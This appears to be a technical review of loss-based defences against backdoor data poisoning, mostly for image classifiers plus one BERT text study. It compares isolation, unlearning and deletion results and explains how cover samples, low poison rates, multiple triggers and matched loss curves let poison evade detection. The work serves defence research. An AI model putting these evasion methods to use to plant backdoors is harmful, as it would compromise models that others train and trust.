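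A 2026 result suggests that poisoned samples do overlap with easy clean images. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* describes a defence that, without ranking samples, trains an extra branch alongside the main network to absorb whatever a backdoor makes easy to learn, so that the main network does not learn it. This kept the backdoor out at a 1% poison rate, but clean accuracy was relatively low under BadNets and Blend. The paper attributes this to weak backdoors being harder to distinguish from clean patterns that are also easy to learn. The branch presumably absorbs some of those patterns too. Loss ranking also relies on how easily samples are learned, so the same confusion would put clean images in its isolated set.

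### Backdoors that work despite a high training loss

The loss gap can be missing for reasons other than a small poison rate. Wu and colleagues tracked the losses of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images in PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, while varying the poison rate and trigger strength. In most runs the poisoned loss fell much faster than the clean loss, and a higher poison rate or a stronger trigger made it fall faster still. In some BadNets runs, however, the poisoned training loss was not lower than the clean loss, even though the backdoor worked very well on test images.

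They guess that the BadNets trigger is so small that random augmentation of the training images sometimes cuts it off. This is quite believable. A common form of augmentation adds a four-pixel border to a CIFAR-10 image and then cuts out a random 32-by-32 window. If the trigger is a 3-by-3 square right in the corner of the original image, the window misses it entirely in 32 of the 81 possible positions, about 40%, and includes all of it in only 25.

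When random cropping removes the trigger, the image is a mislabelled frog. If each of these images has a loss of 4.6, the average loss on poisoned samples would be at least 1.8, even if the network had zero loss whenever the trigger was intact. Test images are not randomly cropped, so the trigger is always present and the attack succeeds.

A defender should be able to avoid this failure fairly easily by augmenting images during training but computing the ranking loss on the original images, where the trigger is whole and a network that has learned it will give a low loss. Li and colleagues used no augmentation at all before isolation. However, cropping also makes the trigger slower to learn because many poisoned images in each epoch don't show it, and computing the loss on the originals would not fix that.

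Wu and colleagues also report that the loss gap Anti-Backdoor Learning uses is smaller at low poison rates. For one clean-label attack, the samples the defence isolated as suspect were all poisoned at a 10% poison rate and all clean at 5%. They conclude more broadly that a higher poison rate does not always help the attacker, since it makes poisoned samples easier to find for defences that look for differences between poisoned and clean data. This qualifies the 2021 argument that strong attacks are easier to detect, because an attack can be strong, meaning the trigger almost always works on the finished model, even if the model did not learn the trigger early in training.

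### Cover samples can reverse the order

With few poisoned samples, the network learns the trigger late. Cover samples, which contain the trigger but keep their correct labels, have a stronger effect because they train the network to ignore it. Poisoned samples train the network to predict the attacker's label, such as "aeroplane", when the trigger is present, so the two kinds of sample produce conflicting updates. While these updates conflict, the network learns the ordinary features of the images, which help it classify every clean image and every cover sample.

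This is why the recall of Anti-Backdoor Learning against AdapBlend was 0% at both poison rates. The result is clearest at the 5% rate, where a random 5% of the data would have included about 125 of the 2,500 poisoned images. A recall that rounds to 0% means the isolated set included at most 12. At the 0.3% rate it included none of the 150, which would happen in only about one in 2,000 random selections. The AUC was below 0.5 at both rates, so clean images tended to have lower losses than poisoned ones across the whole ranking, not only at the bottom.

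Raising the isolation rate would not make sense, because the poisoned images are concentrated among the highest losses. Flagging the highest losses instead would also be a poor choice, at least for a defender who does not know which kind of attack to expect. It would miss the ordinary patch attack, and in clean data it would flag rare, unusual and mislabelled images.

Chen and colleagues reported that PIPD defends against AdapBlend, but Guo and colleagues found that this holds only when the dataset contains no cover samples. Both findings can be right, because "AdapBlend" refers to two different datasets, and only one contains the cover samples that reverse the order.

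Concealment makes the attack less effective. AdapBlend succeeded 82% of the time at a 5% poison rate and 51% at 0.3%, while the patch attack succeeded at least 99% of the time at both. When Guo and colleagues added cover samples to a clean-label attack, its success rate fell to 2%. Still, a backdoor that works half the time is dangerous in most applications, and a loss ranking would not reveal it.

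### Possible repairs

Guo and colleagues propose a defence, Prototype-Guided Robust Learning, that needs 100 images the defender knows to be clean, ten from each class. It combines two checks that fail in different situations.

In one check, the defender trains the network on the clean images for five epochs, then averages its internal representations of each class's images to get a *prototype* for that class. Each training image gets a provisional label from the nearest prototype, with an adjustment that keeps all the images from being assigned to one class. The network trains only on images whose provisional label matches their dataset label. A frog image with the trigger and the label "aeroplane" should fail this check as long as the network still classifies it by its frog features.

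The other check measures how far an image's representation lies from those of the known-clean images with the same label, and gives each image a weight between −1 and 1. The network learns from images with positive weights and unlearns images with negative ones.

| Recall on CIFAR-10 | Patch, 5% poison | Patch, 0.3% poison | Cover samples, 5% poison | Cover samples, 0.3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
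| Label check alone | 1% | 5% | 98% | 95% |
| Distance check alone | 98% | 99% | 99% | 7% |
| Both together | 99% | 100% | 96% | 86% |

The label check depends on the network learning clean images before the trigger, which is the reverse of what Anti-Backdoor Learning needs. Cover samples produce this order, so the check works well against attacks that use them. Surprisingly, it caught only 5% of the poisoned images in the patch attack at a 0.3% poison rate, where the loss ranking also failed. The network seems to learn the trigger too late for a loss ranking at epoch 10 and too early for a label check that runs throughout training. The comparison is loose because the training schedules differ, but it suggests that a defense can't rely on either order at low poison rates.

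With both checks, clean accuracy stayed above 91% and attack success below 2% in all of Guo and colleagues' main tests, but precision was much less impressive. Against the patch attack at a 0.3% poison rate, the defence set aside about 1,500 clean images (a 3% false positive rate) along with the 150 poisoned ones, so only about 9% of the images it set aside were poisoned. That is tolerable here because 1,500 images are a small part of the data. The defence also depends on how many clean images the defender has. With one per class instead of ten, against the patch attack at a 5% poison rate, the false positive rate rose to 7% and clean accuracy fell to 87%.

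The distance check relies on poisoned images lying apart from clean ones. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Backdoor Defense via Enhanced Splitting and Trap Isolation* that poisoned samples do not always look like outliers, and they propose a defence called ESTI for such cases. ESTI uses backdoored models to help split the training data into clean and poisoned subsets, then assigns the poisoned subset to an extra "trap" class. According to Yu and colleagues, the final model can then classify images with the trigger as the trap class instead of the attacker's target.

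Some defenders have no images they can be sure are clean. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2025) object to defences that need such images, citing privacy concerns and scarce data. Their paper, *Bi-perspective Splitting Defense*, proposes a defence that doesn't need them.

Another approach is to raise the poison rate artificially. Zhao and Wressnegger keep the half of the data with the lowest loss, raise the loss on the other half, and repeat with a smaller subset. If all 150 poisoned images survived a cut to 25,000 images and then a cut to 10,000, the poison rate would rise from 0.3% to 0.6% and then to 1.5%. A batch of 128 would then contain an average of 1.9 poisoned images instead of 0.4, so the network would learn the trigger sooner. The first cut is the hardest because it relies on the loss ranking at the original poison rate. For the patch attack, an AUC above 0.5 suggests that keeping a large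 subset could retain a good share of the poisoned images, although keeping only 5% of the data lost nearly all of them. With cover samples, even the larger subset would tend to exclude the poisoned images.

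## When poisoned samples are many or carry several triggers

A high poison rate makes the loss ranking easier to get right. The trigger appears many times in every batch, so the network learns it early, and even a random selection from a dataset with 70% poison would be about 70% poisoned. But recall is low, because a 1% isolated set can hold at most 1.4% of the poison at that rate. On CIFAR-10, the other 34,500 poisoned images stay in the rest of the data, so the defence depends on how well unlearning works with the 500 in the isolated set.

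### Unlearning from 1% of the data

Li and colleagues tested this in 2021 by keeping the isolation rate at 1% and raising the poison rate to 50% and then 70%. Without a defence, all four attacks succeeded 100% of the time at a 50% poison rate. The table shows the results after Anti-Backdoor Learning, with their main results at a 10% poison rate for comparison.

| Attack | Attack success, 10% poison | 50% poison | 70% poison | Clean accuracy, 10% poison | 50% poison | 70% poison |
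|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.04% | 4.98% | 5.02% | 86.11% | 70.52% | 70.11% |
| Trojan | 3.81% | 16.11% | 29.29% | 87.46% | 68.56% | 68.79% |
| Blend | 16.23% | 27.28% | 62.28% | 84.06% | 64.19% | 64.43% |
| Dynamic | 18.46% | 25.74% | 69.36% | 85.34% | 61.32% | 62.09% |

The balance inside the unlearning loss partly explains this. If the isolated set contains only poisoned samples, the push to forget the trigger has a weight of 1, and the push to keep it has a weight equal to the poisoned share of the remaining data: 9% at a 10% poison rate, 49% at 50% and 70% at 70%. If the network treats all triggered images alike, the net push to forget is 0.91, 0.51 and 0.30 at those rates. The network should still forget the trigger at a 70% poison rate, but the net push is a third as strong as at 10%, and the unlearning stage is short.

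Isolating more data would make little difference. At a 70% poison rate, if the defender isolated 20% of the data and every isolated image was poisoned, 25,000 of the remaining 40,000 images would still be poisoned. The net push would rise only from 0.30 to 0.38.

This doesn't explain why BadNets was hardly affected while Blend and Dynamic recovered. The Dynamic attack gives each image its own pattern, so forgetting 500 patterns may not carry over to the other 34,500 images. Blend uses one fixed pattern, but Li and colleagues suspect it is harder to isolate and unlearn because it mixes with the image background, and clean images can contain similar patterns. Some of the isolated images may also have been clean, but Li and colleagues did not publish precision at these poison rates.

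The poison itself causes most of the lost accuracy. At a 50% poison rate, undefended models had a clean accuracy of 66.15% to 75.31%, and the defence lowered it by a further two to five points. Oddly, accuracy barely changed between poison rates of 50% and 70%, although the number of clean images fell from 25,000 to 15,000. The paper does not discuss this.

Li and colleagues concede that the method fails when 70% of the training samples are poisoned, but argue that nobody should train a model on such a dataset. This argument is reasonable for these four attacks, because at least 70% of the training labels would be "aeroplane" and a defender who counted them would notice. It is weaker if an attacker spreads the poisoned samples over several target classes, which could keep the label counts even.

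Unlearning can also fail at ordinary poison rates. *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024) re-ran the method with ResNet-18 at a 10% poison rate. On CIFAR-10, WaNet still succeeded 55.81% of the time. On the GTSRB traffic signs, Blend succeeded 97.70% of the time and WaNet 99.92%, while BadNets and Trojan stayed below 0.1%. The paper doesn't report precision or recall for these runs, so the isolated sets may have included clean samples, or been pure but not enough to remove the backdoor.

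### How much poison deletion can leave behind

Deleting the isolated images and retraining was one of ten alternatives to unlearning that Li and colleagues tried against BadNets at a 10% poison rate. These are some of the results with 1% and with 20% of the data isolated:

| What the defender does | Attack success, 1% isolated | Clean accuracy, 1% isolated | Attack success, 20% isolated | Clean accuracy, 20% isolated |
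|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the isolated set and retrain from scratch | 100% | 85.24% | 11.21% | 86.02% |
| Relabel the isolated images using a model trained on the rest | 100% | 83.91% | 21.26% | 84.38% |
| Shuffle the labels of the isolated images | 99.98% | 82.76% | 30.23% | 83.76% |
| Delete the isolated set and fine-tune the last layers | 100% | 67.32% | 22.33% | 77.65% |
| Unlearn the isolated set | 3.04% | 86.11% | 3.04% | 86.11% |

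Only unlearning worked with 1% of samples isolated, and none of the alternatives got the attack success rate below 11% even with 20% isolated. The unlearning figures are identical at 1% and 20% and match the paper's main result at 1%, so Li and colleagues probably did not rerun it at 20%.

The 11.21% suggests that some poisoned images survived the deletion. A 2024 paper by Zhao and Wressnegger shows how few surviving images are enough to implant a backdoor. They trained ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 data for 20 epochs, then changed every image's pixels very slightly in the direction that raised its loss. The model's prediction stays the same under such a change if the image has a strong trigger, but changes for most clean images. They deleted the images whose loss stayed low and trained a new model on the rest.

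After deletion, about 54 of the 5,000 poisoned BadNets images were still in the data, and the new model had an attack success rate of 4.53%. For the Dynamic attack, about 132 were left, and the success rate was 99.93%. Deletion therefore failed to stop the Dynamic attack despite a recall of about 97%.

The number of poisoned images left behind matters more than the share removed, so a deletion defence needs higher recall as the poison rate rises. If the defender can tolerate 50 remaining poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the required recall is 90% at a 1% poison rate, 99% at 10% and 99.8% at 50%.

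Zhao and Wressnegger combine deletion with adversarial training. They train the final model on images with small pixel changes designed to mislead it, which also weakens subtle triggers. This cut the Dynamic attack's success rate from 99.93% to 6.88%. It cut Blend's to 2.59%, although the deletion step had removed almost none of the Blend poison. But it also lowered clean accuracy to about 83%, compared with about 93% for ordinary training on the same images.

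### Several triggers in one dataset

Unlearning from a small isolated set relies on the poisoned images sharing one trigger. An attacker can use several triggers, and separate attackers might poison the same web-scraped dataset without knowing about each other.

An attacker could use five triggers on 1,000 images each, for a total poison rate of 10%. If the network learns one trigger much faster than the others, its images could fill all 500 places in the isolated set. Precision would be 100% and recall 10%, the same as in a perfect run with a single trigger. But the defence would have isolated half of the poison for one trigger and none for the other four, so unlearning would do little about those four backdoors. The defender would have to measure recall for each trigger to see the problem.

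Networks can learn many triggers at once. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) put ten different triggers into CIFAR-10 and found that most of them worked well together at a total poison rate of 10%. None of the removal defences they tested fully eliminated any of the ten, though they did not test Anti-Backdoor Learning.

Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) did include a version of it in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*. They trained a large network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 with seven attacks at once, each aimed at a different class and no two sharing an image. They report a total poison rate of about 8%, but their appendix lists 1% for each of six attacks and 0.05%, or 25 images, for Narcissus, which adds up to only 6.05%. The appendix also mentions a maximum of 3%, so one of the attacks probably used 3% instead of 1%.

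Alex and colleagues found the unlearning in Anti-Backdoor Learning unstable, so their version instead deletes the 15% of images with the lowest loss and retrains from scratch. The table shows how often each attack succeeded when used alone and when all seven were present. The last column is for BaDLoss, their proposed defence.

| Attack | Alone, no defence | Alone, lowest-loss 15% deleted | All seven, no defence | All seven, lowest-loss 15% deleted | All seven, BaDLoss |
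|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-pixel patch | 92.93% | 92.36% | 91.58% | 94.00% | 1.71% |
| Single pixel | 67.12% | 57.91% | 34.97% | 71.29% | 0.92% |
| Blended random noise | 99.99% | 99.90% | 99.27% | 99.14% | 6.16% |
| Blended dimple pattern | 99.88% | 99.87% | 96.74% | 99.90% | 4.29% |
| Sinusoidal stripes | 18.90% | 39.07% | 45.36% | 62.86% | 33.52% |
| Narcissus | 75.60% | 81.59% | 99.93% | 4.99% | 7.81% |
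| Frequency pattern | 99.97% | 98.68% | 99.98% | 14.92% | 1.44% |
| Average | 79.20% | 81.34% | 81.12% | 63.87% | 7.98% |

With all seven attacks present, deleting the lowest-loss images stopped Narcissus and most of the frequency attack but left the other five working. Fast triggers crowding slow ones out of the deleted set can't be the main cause, because the set had room for 7,500 images and only about 4,000 were poisoned. The defence also failed against each attack on its own, when no other triggers were present.

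The more likely cause is that each trigger was rare. In Zhao and Wressnegger's 2024 paper, BadNets on ResNet-18 produced a clear gap between the training losses of poisoned and clean samples at a 10% poison rate, but the gap disappeared at 1%. Samples from seven attacks at about 1% each are therefore harder to separate by loss than samples from one attack at 8%, so the total poison rate is a poor predictor of whether ranking by loss will work.

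The GTSRB results are better evidence that triggers interfere with each other. Alex and colleagues used six attacks there, leaving out Narcissus, with a total poison rate of about 10%. When each attack was used alone, the same deletion method cut the success rate of the patch attack to 1.97% and of the frequency attack to 8.62%. With all six present, those rates were 92.83% and 100%. Poisoned images from the other attacks could have filled more than half of the deleted set, which might explain the difference. Alex and colleagues report that losses are less stable when a network learns several triggers, which could also have disturbed the ranking.

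One trigger can make another more effective. On GTSRB, the single-pixel attack succeeded 1% of the time alone and 93.11% of the time alongside the others. Alex and colleagues suspect that the patch attack, which uses the same corner of the image, trains the network to attend to that corner.

### Comparing samples with known-clean ones

BaDLoss is based on the observation that some poisons are easier to learn than clean images and others are harder. Alex and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images with blended random noise were harder to learn than ordinary images at a low poison rate and easier at a high one. A defence that flags only low losses misses the hard ones, so BaDLoss flags images that the network learns unusually quickly or slowly.

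The defender needs 250 images known to be clean, called *probes*, and leaves them in the training data. The network trains for 30 epochs, and the defender records the loss of every image at the end of each epoch. Each image then has a list of up to 30 losses, its *loss curve*, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per epoch. The anomaly score of image i is its average distance to the 50 probes with the most similar curves:

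$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{g \in \text{NN}(s_i)} \lVert s_i - g \rVert_2$$

Here s_i is the image's loss curve and NN(s_i) contains the curves of its 50 nearest probes. The published method takes the logarithm of this average, which does not change the ranking. The defender discards the 40% of images with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nearby probes all have losses of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2 over three epochs. A poisoned image with a fast trigger has losses of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0, which puts it at a distance of 2.5 from the probes. A poisoned image with a slow trigger has losses of 4.6, 4.2 and 3.5, at a distance of 4.4. A clean image has losses of 1.8, 1.6 and 1.0, at a distance of 0.3. Ranking by low loss would catch the image with the fast trigger but put the one with the slow trigger at the bottom of the list of suspects,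 whereas BaDLoss flags both.

With seven attacks on CIFAR-10, BaDLoss cut the average attack success rate from 81.12% to 7.98%. The sinusoidal attack remained the most successful, at 33.52%. With the same settings on GTSRB, BaDLoss cut the average from 89.24% to 10.29%, although the frequency attack still succeeded 49.32% of the time.

These results partly reflect how much data BaDLoss discards. On CIFAR-10 it removes about 20,000 images, but the training set contains only about 4,000 poisoned ones, so its precision cannot exceed roughly 20%. Clean accuracy was about three points lower than with no defence. Alex and colleagues do not report how many of the poisoned images BaDLoss removed. The comparison with the loss ranking is also uneven, since that method discarded only 15% of the data and had no known-clean images to use.

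Alex and colleagues acknowledge that an informed attacker could defeat the method by choosing triggers and poison rates that give poisoned images the same loss curves as clean ones. An attacker who trains the trigger could add a term to the trigger's training objective that rewards matching loss curves.

### Training a model to find the poison

HARVEY, the Zhao and Wressnegger defence that repeatedly trains on low-loss data, aims for near-complete recall without any known-clean images. It trains a model that is good at the backdoor and bad at everything else, then uses that model to identify the poisoned images. Most splitting defences instead try to model the clean data and flag whatever does not fit.

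It begins with 20 epochs of ordinary training and puts the half of the data with the lowest loss in a suspect set. The defender then trains a new network, the *reference model*, in rounds. Each round begins with ten epochs of training on the current suspects, followed by one epoch that raises the model's loss on images from the presumed-clean set that it classifies correctly. The defender then splits the whole dataset again, marking an image as suspect if the reference model gives its label a probability above 50%. Only the half of these suspects with the lowest loss goes into the next round of training, along with a few images from any class that would otherwise be missing. The split stabilizes after about ten rounds.

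The 50% cut-off applies to the probability, not to a fixed share of the data, so the number of suspects can grow with the number of poisoned images. This avoids the limit that a 1% isolation rate puts on recall.

By the end, the reference model is so biased towards the target class that it also flags most of the clean images in that class, such as ordinary aeroplanes. The defender therefore uses the losses of the first-round reference model, which still recognises some normal features, to return clean images to the training data. The final model trains for 100 epochs on everything that is no longer suspect.

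The table gives results for the five dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 at a 10% poison rate. The last column gives results from Zhao and Wressnegger's re-run of Anti-Backdoor Learning.

| Attack | Recall | Precision | Poisoned images left | Clean images discarded | Attack success, HARVEY | Attack success, Anti-Backdoor Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 55.69% | 0 | about 3,980 | 0.56% | 0.37% |
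| Trojan | 99.82% | 74.57% | 9 | about 1,700 | 0.93% | 1.24% |
| Blend | 100% | 69.79% | 0 | about 2,160 | 0.58% | 6.59% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 67.62% | 0 | about 2,390 | 0.77% | 6.32% |
| WaNet | 98.54% | 67.37% | 73 | about 2,390 | 1.22% | 55.81% |

Recall was high enough for deletion to work, and clean accuracy stayed between 93.11% and 93.96%, within one percentage point of the undefended models. The small WideResNet-16-1 gave similar results, with recall of at least 99.42% on every attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset, recall was at least 99% and average precision rose to about 91%.

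Raising the loss on presumed-clean images is an important part of HARVEY. When Zhao and Wressnegger left it out, clean accuracy against the Dynamic attack fell from 93.11% to 80.92% and attack success rose from 0.77% to 7.16%. HARVEY took 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.52 hours for ordinary training.

All of these tests used one trigger at a time. The poison rate was 10%, except in the clean-label tests, where half or all of the target class was poisoned. At a 70% poison rate, the initial presumed-clean half would contain at least 10,000 poisoned images, and the reference model would learn the trigger from one half of the data while unlearning it from the other. It might still recover, since every round splits the whole dataset again.

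Several triggers could be harder to handle. If the network learns one trigger slowly, HARVEY's initial low-loss ranking may leave most images with that trigger in the presumed-clean half, where the reference model either isn't trained on them or unlearns their trigger. Their losses would then stay high in every round, and the final model would train on them as clean data.

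## When clean samples are learned just as quickly

The ranking can fail because the network learns the trigger late. It can also fail when the network learns the trigger in the first few epochs, if it learns some clean images equally fast.

Isolation takes only the images with the lowest losses, so the poisoned images have to rank below the easiest clean images, not just below the average one. Suppose CIFAR-10 has 5,000 poisoned images, all with losses near zero, and 2% of the 45,000 clean images reach near-zero loss just as early. These might be aeroplanes against a plain sky, or several nearly identical pictures of one car. The 500 isolated images would then come from 5,900 candidates, whose order depends on differences as small as that between a predicted probability of 99.9% and one of 99.99%. If the order were random, the isolated set would include about 76 clean images and precision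 would be 85%. If the 900 clean images had slightly lower losses than the poisoned ones, they would fill all 500 places and precision would be zero.

The same 900 clean images reduce precision more when the poison rate is lower. If they were ranked in random order with the poisoned images, precision would be 36% at a 1% poison rate and 14% at 0.3%, even if the network had learned the trigger perfectly.

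### How a loss threshold holds back easy clean images

Li and colleagues tested BadNets at a 10% poison rate, isolating 1% of the data after 20 epochs. They ran the test with and without local gradient ascent, which raises any loss below the threshold gamma. The run without it shows how often clean samples are learned as quickly as poisoned ones when nothing keeps their losses from falling.

| Dataset | Training images | Learning rate | Precision, ordinary training | Precision, gamma of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 |
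|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.1 | 26% | 100% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 39,252 | 0.01 | 89% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset | 12,406 | 0.1 | 21% | 100% |

The 26% precision on CIFAR-10 has two possible explanations. The lowest-loss clean and poisoned images may have been mixed at random, in which case nearly a third of the clean images, about 14,200, had losses as low as the poisoned ones, and isolating more images would not raise precision. Or only 370 clean images may have had lower losses than almost every poisoned one, in which case the next few thousand images isolated would be almost entirely poisoned. Precision at a single cut-off can't distinguish the two.

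The GTSRB result is surprising because traffic signs are easy to classify. The same network reaches 97.87% accuracy on them when trained on clean data, so many clean images should have very low losses. The learning rate is a likely explanation. It was ten times lower than for the other two datasets, so the network had probably not finished fitting the clean signs by epoch 20.

Local gradient ascent helps because it acts on each sample separately and so removes the lower tail of the clean distribution. An easy clean image that would otherwise reach a loss of 0.001 gets pushed back up once it falls below 0.5. The poisoned losses fall fast enough to escape this push, and the gradient of the loss suggests how. The strength of the push on the network's score for the labelled class is

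$$\left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y}\right| = 1 - p_y = 1 - e^{-\ell}$$

where z_y is that score and p_y is the probability of the label. At a loss of 0.4 the push is 0.33, and at a loss of 0.01 it is only 0.01. A clean image drifts just below the threshold and gets a strong push back. The poisoned images all depend on the same trigger, and a batch of 128 contains about 13 of them, so a few updates can take them from well above the threshold to almost zero, where the push is some 30 times weaker. Any group of clean images that shares one very easy feature could escape in the same way.

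Li and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which caps confidence on all samples alike by training the network towards a probability of roughly 80% on the label instead of 100%. They then isolated the samples with the highest confidence. This did much worse against the Trojan, Blend and Dynamic attacks, and they suspect that clean and poisoned samples ended up with similar confidence.

The 100% figures are encouraging, but the test of gamma used only the BadNets attack, and BadNets at a 10% poison rate is about the easiest case for a loss ranking. Higher thresholds widened the loss gap, but at 1.5 the losses also fluctuated more. Li and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might keep the poisoned losses high on purpose. In 2021 it was unclear how to do so without controlling the training, but cover samples have since made it possible.

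### When to rank the samples

Without a threshold, the ranking gets worse as training continues. The poisoned losses fall close to zero within a few epochs, and the clean losses keep falling towards them. Once a network has trained long enough to memorise its data, almost every sample has a loss near zero, and the ranking does little to identify samples with the trigger.

Local gradient ascent should make the timing less critical. Li and colleagues tested this by ending the first stage after 10, 20, 30 or 40 epochs. The table shows the attack success rate after the whole defence, followed by clean accuracy, at a 10% poison rate.

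| Attack | First stage ends after 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 30 epochs | 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.12% / 85.30% | 3.04% / 86.11% | 3.22% / 85.60% | 4.05% / 84.28% |
| Trojan | 5.04% / 85.12% | 3.66% / 87.46% | 3.81% / 87.25% | 4.96% / 85.14% |
| Blend | 16.34% / 84.22% | 16.23% / 84.06% | 19.87% / 83.83% | 18.78% / 81.53% |
| Dynamic | 25.33% / 84.12% | 18.46% / 85.34% | 20.56% / 85.23% | 19.15% / 83.44% |

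The defence works whichever epoch is chosen. But these results are for the final model, and unlearning can succeed with an impure isolated set, so isolation precision may have changed much more than the attack success rates did. The drop in clean accuracy at 40 epochs could mean that more clean images were among the suspects, or that the network had less time for ordinary training afterwards.

Chen and colleagues trained for much longer in their defence, PIPD. In their method section, they describe training with local gradient ascent for "a few epochs" before ranking, but they list 200 in their experimental settings. Their final results were nearly perfect at a 5% poison rate, so either the threshold preserved the gap for 200 epochs or the later steps made up for a poor ranking.

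### Pretrained models

In all these experiments the network started from random weights, but many practitioners fine-tune a model pretrained on a large general dataset. Such a model already has features that separate frogs from aeroplanes, so fine-tuning mostly has to connect them to the labels. Clean losses could fall within the first epoch, while the model would still have to learn the trigger from scratch. Poisoned frogs would also be harder to fit at first, because all the features the model already recognises in them are evidence against "aeroplane". The loss gap could therefore close much sooner, or open late, and ranking samples by loss at epoch 20 might be useless.

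The closest measurement comes from text. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SEEP*, fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, for three epochs on four poisoned text datasets, mostly at a 20% poison rate. They ranked the training examples by confidence, averaged over the epochs:

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\frac{1}{1-p_e(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

Here E is the number of epochs and p_e is the probability the model gives example i's label after epoch e. Within a single epoch, this score ranks examples in the same order as the loss. The average over epochs differs because it gives great weight to probabilities near 100%. An example with probabilities of 90%, 99% and 99.9% scores 370, while one with 97%, 98% and 98% scores 44, although its mean probability is higher. He and colleagues found this score more reliable than the plain mean, especially against advanced attacks.

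Even so, they judged the ranking too weak to use alone, because part of it mixed clean and poisoned examples. In a preliminary test on film reviews with rare words as the trigger, the examples they could identify as poisoned were typically in the top 5%, and a lower cutoff risked including clean ones. If that test used their main poison rate of 20%, the reliable part of the ranking held at most a quarter of the poison. They therefore took only the top 1% as a starting point and then searched for examples with similar internal representations. They did not repeat the ranking on a network with random starting weights, so we can't tell from this experiment whether pretraining made the gap smaller.

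Comparable measurements are hard to find for pretrained image models or for models trained on images and text together. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the last block of an ImageNet model, but only after using a network trained from scratch to rank the samples. When they isolated and removed 20% of the data, the attack success rate was 12.18% and clean accuracy was 75.10%.

Some evidence also comes from pretraining on a tiny scale. ESTI, the defence that assigns suspected poison to a trap class, ranks samples with a model first trained on a small clean set. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* reports that, at a 0.3% poison rate with a patch trigger, ESTI had a recall of 100% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2% for Anti-Backdoor Learning. On ImageNette, a small ten-class subset of ImageNet, ESTI had 0% and Anti-Backdoor Learning had 43%. The two methods also differ in other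 ways, such as their learning rates, so these results don't isolate the effect of pretraining.

A defender who wants to fine-tune a pretrained model can avoid this problem by ranking the data with a small network trained from scratch, because the ranking model doesn't have to be the one deployed.

### Triggers that resemble ordinary image content

Some triggers look like things found in ordinary photographs, such as the faint pattern that Blend mixes into the whole image and the stripes that SIG adds. Li and colleagues suspect this is why their defence sometimes did worse than its rivals against these two attacks. The table shows the attack success rates from 2021.

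| | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend, Anti-Backdoor Learning | 16.23% | 24.59% | 21.42% |
| Blend, best of three rivals | 4.56% | 6.83% | 19.23% |
| SIG, Anti-Backdoor Learning | 0.09% | 5.13% | 0.18% |
| SIG, best of three rivals | 0.14% | 4.64% | 5.15% |

The explanation fits Blend but seems unnecessary for SIG. The defence removed SIG almost completely on two datasets and trailed the best rival by half a percentage point on the third.

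These results also cover the whole defence, so they don't show whether the ranking or the unlearning was at fault. In *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples* (2022), Chen, Wu and Wang, a different team from PIPD's, ran an experiment that helps to separate the two. Their defence ranks images by how far the network's internal representation moves when the images are rotated and distorted. It then alternates between unlearning the 5% ranked most suspicious and relearning the 20% ranked cleanest. They replaced their ranking with the loss ranking from Anti-Backdoor Learning and kept everything else the same, with ResNet-18 and a 10% poison rate.

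With the loss ranking, the Blend attack still succeeded 24.72% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% with their own ranking. The rest of the procedure was identical, so the loss ranking must have selected worse samples. They report that the loss ranking worked well against the other three attacks in this test, including SIG. But SIG succeeded 98.84% of the time when they ran the complete Anti-Backdoor Learning procedure, which suggests that this failure came mainly from the unlearning stage or its settings.

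For Blend, the complete procedure gave the opposite of the 2021 result. One version of the attack succeeded only 0.22% of the time, but clean accuracy fell to 58.46%, from 92.09% without a defence. Clean images in the isolated set would cause such a drop in accuracy, and so would unlearning for too long.

Direct measurements show a smaller difference. In the re-run by Chen and colleagues, recall for Blend and Refool, whose trigger is a reflection, was about seven points lower than for BadNets. But recall was nearly as low for Trojan, whose trigger looks nothing like a natural artefact, and Trojan had the most false positives of the dirty-label attacks. Resemblance to natural content is therefore at most part of the cause.

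### Whether a trigger differs from a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that poisoned samples are difficult in principle to separate from clean ones. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet and kept the label "cat", so every altered image was a plausible, correctly labeled photograph of a cat in a hat. A model trained on this data tended to classify other images as cats when they added a hat. An attacker may not need to alter the training data at all, since adding a tennis ball to an image can already make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", and adding deer antlers has a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models.

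They conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a backdoor trigger cannot be told apart from a feature already in the data. Every defence must therefore rely on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Loss-based isolation assumes that the network learns the trigger before anything else, but easy clean images violate this assumption without any help from an attacker.

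Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be a model's average output on examples with a certain feature when exactly k such examples are in its training set, where a higher output means a more confident correct answer. The strength of the feature is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

or how much one more example changes the model. If a backdoor works, g must be low with no poisoned examples and high with all of them, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. And if some natural feature is stronger than the trigger, they argue, that feature would make a better backdoor, so a defence has no reason to flag the trigger first.

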